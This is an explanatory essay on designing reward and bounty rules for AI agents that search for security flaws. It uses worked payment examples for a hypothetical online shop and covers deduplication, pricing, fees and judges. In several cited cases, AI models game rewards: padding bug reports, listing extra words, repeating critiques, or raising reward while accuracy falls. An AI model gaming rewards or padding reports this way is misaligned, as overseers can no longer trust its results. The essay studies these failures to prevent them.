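The company should first decide what it values. Here it wants a shop that is harder to attack, which requires repairing flaws. Paying per repair would match that aim closely, but the reward would then depend on programmers who may be months behind. For example, most of the findings Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers are still unpatched. Paying for confirmed flaws is a reasonable compromise if the price reflects how much a repair would help. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), the Firefox bounty now concentrates on the highest-impact work and requires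 higher quality and novelty.

Next, the designer chooses the smallest unit that has this value by itself. A useful test is whether the company would pay for the unit if it never received another. A root cause passes because a programmer can repair it. One of the ten error messages barely passes, since a programmer who sees only that one may patch a single page. Half of an attack chain may fail the test, and a reasoning step that contains only a heading fails it.

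The whole search would also pass as a single unit, which would leave nothing to split. But the company then wouldn't learn about the exposed card numbers until the agent had finished with the error messages. Smaller units give quicker feedback, while larger ones take less time to read and leave fewer places to split the work. For the shop, using the root cause as the unit seems the best compromise.

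### When two reports count as one

The company could compare reports by their wording, by their location in the code or by the repair they need. Comparing wording takes the least work, but it fails when the agent rephrases a report. Comparing locations counts the ten error messages as ten flaws. Comparing repairs works best, but someone has to write the repairs first.

Code4rena's *Judging criteria* groups findings if fixing the root cause "in a reasonable manner" would stop them all. The word "reasonable" fills a gap in the CVE catalogue's test, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. Code4rena also treats several filings of one flaw by the same participant as a single filing, which removes the simplest way to split a finding.

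Once a repair exists, the company can check the grouping by rerunning all ten demonstrations. It can pay for the first report immediately and wait to pay for the others until it has done this check.

Suppose it pays $100 per root cause, but its judge misses one duplicate in ten. The 15 reports contain 12 duplicates, so splitting earns about $120 on average on top of the $300 due, an increase of 40%. A judge who groups reports more readily would miss fewer duplicates, but would also refuse to pay for some separate flaws.

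### Setting the price

If a test can reliably tell whether two reports share a root cause, paying $100 per root cause yields $300 for either set of reports. But it also pays as much for the error messages as for the exposed card numbers. If trivial causes are easier to find, the agent earns the most by looking for those, so paying per root cause stops splitting but still rewards padding.

At $10 per point, the agent earns $1,250 either way, which follows from the proof that only proportional pay resists both splitting and merging. This assumes that the judge gives each report only its share of the cause's value, which is $50 for each place with the order flaw and $5 for each error message. A judge who reads one report at a time is more likely to give each report the cause's full value. The 15 reports would then add up to 100 + (4 × 20) + (10 × 5) = 230 points and earn $2,300. Even with proportional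 pay, the judge therefore needs to compare each report with what the agent has already submitted and give points only for what it adds.

Few payers can tell a 20-point flaw from a 25-point one, and most use a few severity levels. Code4rena gives a high-severity flaw 10 shares of the prize and a medium one 3, while AgentArena starts them at 16 and 8, so a high-severity flaw is worth more than three medium ones on Code4rena and two on AgentArena. Severity levels are easier to apply than exact scores, but every flaw within a level earns the same amount. If the order flaw falls in a $200 level, four reports of it earn $800 unless somebody groups them.

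HackerOne's three-report rule pays the first three reports of a recurring flaw in full. Under this rule, the split version would earn $700 plus two bonuses, while the unsplit version earns $300.

### Charging for each report

A $20 charge per report changes the proportional payments to $1,190 for three reports and $950 for fifteen. The agent now loses $15 on each separate report of an error message. At the flat price, however, it would still earn $1,200 by splitting and $240 by not splitting, so a charge of this size can help only when the price is already sound.

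Charges also encourage merging. A single report covering all three causes would earn $1,230. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the real example of a patent fee schedule that charges for claims beyond the twentieth but almost nothing for length. Specifications, the descriptive part of patents, have grown longer for over two decades, and guides for practitioners recommend combining separate claims as alternatives within one claim. The fees may not explain all of the growth in length, but the advice is plainly a response to them.

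An objection in the same work is that a fee high enough to restrain a wealthy submitter excludes many others. For anyone whose expected return exceeds the fee, it taxes each submission but doesn't limit how many they make. The objection about wealth matters much less in training, where the fee is deducted from a score.

A payer can charge a fee for each unit but waive it for those who submit only one. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a $100 fee for each paper submitted to the 2026 conference, but waived it if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. A team that split one paper into two under the same names would pay $200 instead of nothing, though it could avoid the fee by listing different authors on each paper. The proceeds support reviewers, but *The Price of Submission* (2026) points out that a fee controls how many papers are submitted and doesn't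 ensure careful review.

Only submitters who forfeit their deposits pay, so the conditions for forfeiture matter. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lists deliberately exaggerating the severity of a minor issue as one condition, which is useful when the payment depends on severity. But whoever keeps forfeited deposits gains by rejecting reports. Readers of Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* discuss the risk of scam bounty programmes, and one suggests giving the forfeited money to charity.

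Another reader there praises the contest platform Sherlock for requiring at least two valid bugs and a valid share above 20% before it pays. Such a threshold also needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same bug. An agent that sends three valid reports and 13 false ones has a valid share of 19% and earns nothing. If it splits the three valid reports into fifteen that all count as valid, its share rises to 54% and it qualifies.

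### Choosing the judge

A company that judges reports itself has a financial reason to group them. An independent judge costs more but removes that conflict, provided the judge's pay doesn't depend on how many units pass. At Code4rena, judges decide on validity, severity and duplicates after hearing from the client, and receive part of the prize pool. The client and certified participants then have 48 hours to raise objections, including overlooked duplicates. Participants have a good reason to look for duplicates because they compete for shares of a fixed prize pool.

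A language model can judge thousands of reports cheaply, but its accuracy depends on what it has to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested this on 49 critiques written by AI models. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was correct, it agreed with their own labels 49% of the time. When the model compared the critique's main points with those of a human critic, agreement rose to 86%. Despite the small sample, a difference this large is a reason to give the shop's judge a list of known flaws and earlier reports.

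### The split-and-merge test

Before adopting a rule, the company can take a fixed set of results, package them in several ways and score each version. If the totals differ for any reason other than intended filing charges, the company should treat the difference as a defect in the rule.

| Rule | One report | Three reports, by cause | Fifteen reports, by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per report | $100 | $300 | $1,500 |
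| $100 per root cause | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $100 for each of the first three reports per cause | $100 | $300 | $700 and two bonuses |
| $10 per point, each report judged alone | $1,250 | $1,250 | $2,300 |
| $10 per point added | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $10 per point added, minus $20 per report | $1,230 | $1,190 | $950 |

Three versions are enough to illustrate the test, but a program can try many more. If no report mixes causes and the places are interchangeable, there are 5 ways to group the four places and 42 ways to group the ten, which gives 210 combinations. The testers should also change the order of filing, reword some copies, add empty reports and divide the reports among several accounts.

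The testers should run the reports through the real judge, without a note that they come from one search. A formula may work in theory even though the judge gives every fragment full marks. Because a judge's scores vary, the testers need to score each version several times and compare the averages.

A rule for dividing a prize also needs testing with rivals present. Drastic Watermelon tested the 0.9 rule used in audit contests with up to 19 copies. With one or more rivals, filing two to six copies always earned more than filing one, by up to about 12% of the flaw's full points. When one of four finders filed twice, each of the other three lost 28%. A test with only one submitter would have missed these effects, because a lone submitter always loses by filing again under this rule.

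A rule can pass this test and still be flawed: paying $100 per root cause passes, but it overpays for trivial flaws. The test also covers only the ways of packaging the work that someone thought of, so it makes sense to have an agent search for the one that pays most.

### Signs of splitting

After adopting a rule, the company can look for splitting in the reports it receives.

| Sign | By cause | By place |
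|---|---|---|
| Reports per root cause | 1 | 5 |
| Median worth of a report, in points | 20 | 0.5 |
| Reports closed by a fix that also closes another report | 0% | 93% |

None of these signs is proof. A flaw in a widely shared library can produce many honest reports, and a company that has already repaired its worst flaws should expect the remaining ones to be smaller. The signs are more informative if they change soon after the price changes, or differ sharply between agents working on the same code. The last sign listed is the hardest to explain innocently, but it appears only after the repairs.

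The total reward can hide the problem during training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward gave points for correctness and for basing answers on retrieved text, and subtracted points for wasteful or invalid searches. By update 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma recommends recording each component of the reward for every answer, along with the version of the scoring code. Developers can also use those records to rescore old outputs when they change the unit rule.

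### What coarse units cost

If the company accepts only one report per cause, an agent that finds the order flaw in one place has a reason to wait until it has found the other three before reporting it, while customers' orders remain exposed. The company can avoid this by accepting the first report immediately and letting the agent add to it. If the first place shows most of the problem, it might earn $170 and each of the three later places $10, which keeps the total at $200.

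Merging causes a different delay. A report that combines all three causes may go to the programmer responsible for error messages, who has no access to the payment system, so someone then has to divide the report again.

Coarse units can also leave a model in training with too little to learn from. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a complete root cause, and training compares 16 attempts at a time. In 85% of these groups, no attempt earns a reward, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. Rewarding intermediate progress helps, but the model must not control how its work is divided into units, because models rewarded per step have learned either to add more steps or to put everything in one step.

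Verma suggests rewarding progress only when a program can verify it. For a form-filling task, the program would check that the fields contain the right values instead of counting clicks. For the shop, a developer could reward the agent for reaching vulnerable code, using potential-based shaping so that the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly.

### When nobody can measure the worth

Payers often can't say whether a flaw is worth 5 points or 20, but they can still judge everything a submitter sends as one batch. Code4rena requires each participant to put all low-risk findings in a single report, which judges grade against the others. Only the best three reports earn money, and Code4rena caps the share of the prize set aside for them. Ten reports about error messages would become one entry in the participant's report. Participants can still pad their reports, which works if the judge mistakes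 length for thoroughness.

Comparing whole outputs in pairs is another option. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repeated phrases in a model's writing. The repetition score was 11.5 before training, 13.6 after training with scores from a list of criteria, and 7.5 after training with pairwise comparisons. The pairwise method also changed the order of the training material, so the comparisons may not explain all of the reduction.

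Caps limit the damage without requiring any measure of worth. NIH (2025), the US government's medical research funder, now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead investigator, after AI tools helped some submit more than 40 in one round. But *Position* (2026), on peer review in machine learning, argues that authors facing a strict cap would probably take their names off weaker papers and let their co-authors submit them.

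*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares caps with fees that produce the same amount of reviewing. A cap makes authors choose their best manuscripts, and Lawford derives the condition under which the average reviewed paper is at least as good as under a fee. But a cap limits authors who have many strong papers, while a fee can exclude some authors entirely. The argument for caps holds only if better work earns more. If the shop pays a flat $100 for at most five reports, five error messages earn the full $500, so the agent has no reason to include the card numbers.

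A soft cap reduces the reward gradually. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports that a model learned to list many emotion words because each extra word might match the reference answer. The paper therefore proposes three penalties for lists longer than the reference. If the reference has three words and the model lists six, the penalties are 1/4, 3/6 and log 3/log 6, or about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three require a reference count, which a company searching for unknown flaws doesn't have.

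Random audits let the payer examine a few batches thoroughly. At the flat price, splitting gains $1,200. If the company audits one batch in ten, always detects splitting in those batches, and takes back the gain, it must also fine the submitter more than $10,800 to make splitting unprofitable on average. Honest submitters would reasonably object to such a fine if judges sometimes make mistakes. Auditing half the batches reduces the necessary fine to just over $1,200.

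The payer can also make bonuses depend on a correct result. Verma replaced the sum with

*R* = *F* + *F*σ(*F*)*B*,

where *F* measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the correct one, *B* is the sum of the bonuses and penalties, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. A wrong answer now earns no bonus, and a perfect one earns 73% of it. Verma reports that the model then stopped raising its reward at the expense of accuracy. This is one project's experience with a small model, and the formula has a gap. When *F* is zero, wasteful searches cost nothing either. Verma's later advice is to apply penalties for invalid or repeated actions whether or not the answer is correct.

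Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for models that choose the better of two answers and explain why. A wrong choice earned 0, a right one earned 1, and a right one with a sound critique earned up to 1 more. They first measured soundness as the share of the human critic's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalises points the human didn't make. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its choices became less accurate. Although the bonus already depended on a correct choice, they still had to tell the judge to check for repetition first.

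### Count targets in instructions

Instructions can give an agent a count target even without a reward. If an agent is told to "find as many bugs as possible," every extra report seems to bring it closer to that target.

In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes working with OpenAI to find bugs in heavily audited open-source projects. Its engineers gave the coding agent Codex a goal and let it work alone until it met the conditions for success. One of the worst goals they saw was "find bugs in [X]". Codex couldn't tell when it was done, so it kept running and padded its results with bugs that had no practical effect. The engineers don't mention splitting, but the same goal also allows it.

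A better goal was to find exactly one critical, unreported flaw that a remote attacker could exploit in normal use. It listed assumptions that would disqualify a finding, and required a search for duplicates and a safe demonstration. Codex drafted this goal. The engineers also ask Codex to look for ways a lazy agent could satisfy a goal, then close those loopholes before starting.

When the engineers gave Codex a single goal of finding bugs and covering the compression library zlib broadly, it pursued one aim and neglected the other. They got better results by having Codex pick the five most promising parts of the code, assign each to a separate session and let a sixth session search freely. For the Rust compiler, two different models checked each finding, and a person looked for duplicates before submitting anything. These are the engineers' observations, and they did not run a controlled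 comparison of instructions.

Asking for exactly one flaw also has drawbacks. In the online shop, the agent would report the card-number flaw and stop, leaving the order flaw for another run. Asking for one flaw also still sets a quota. Trail of Bits tells its agents to continue after "no bugs found", which makes sense if they give up too early. But if the code has no critical flaw, the agent can meet the quota only by exaggerating a minor one, so the independent checks are essential.

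For the shop, the company could ask for one report per root cause, starting with the most serious, and have each report list every affected place. It should also say that an empty report is acceptable once the agent has examined its assigned code. The agent may claim to have read code it skipped, so the company needs a way to check. Trail of Bits built a tool that records which lines Codex has read.
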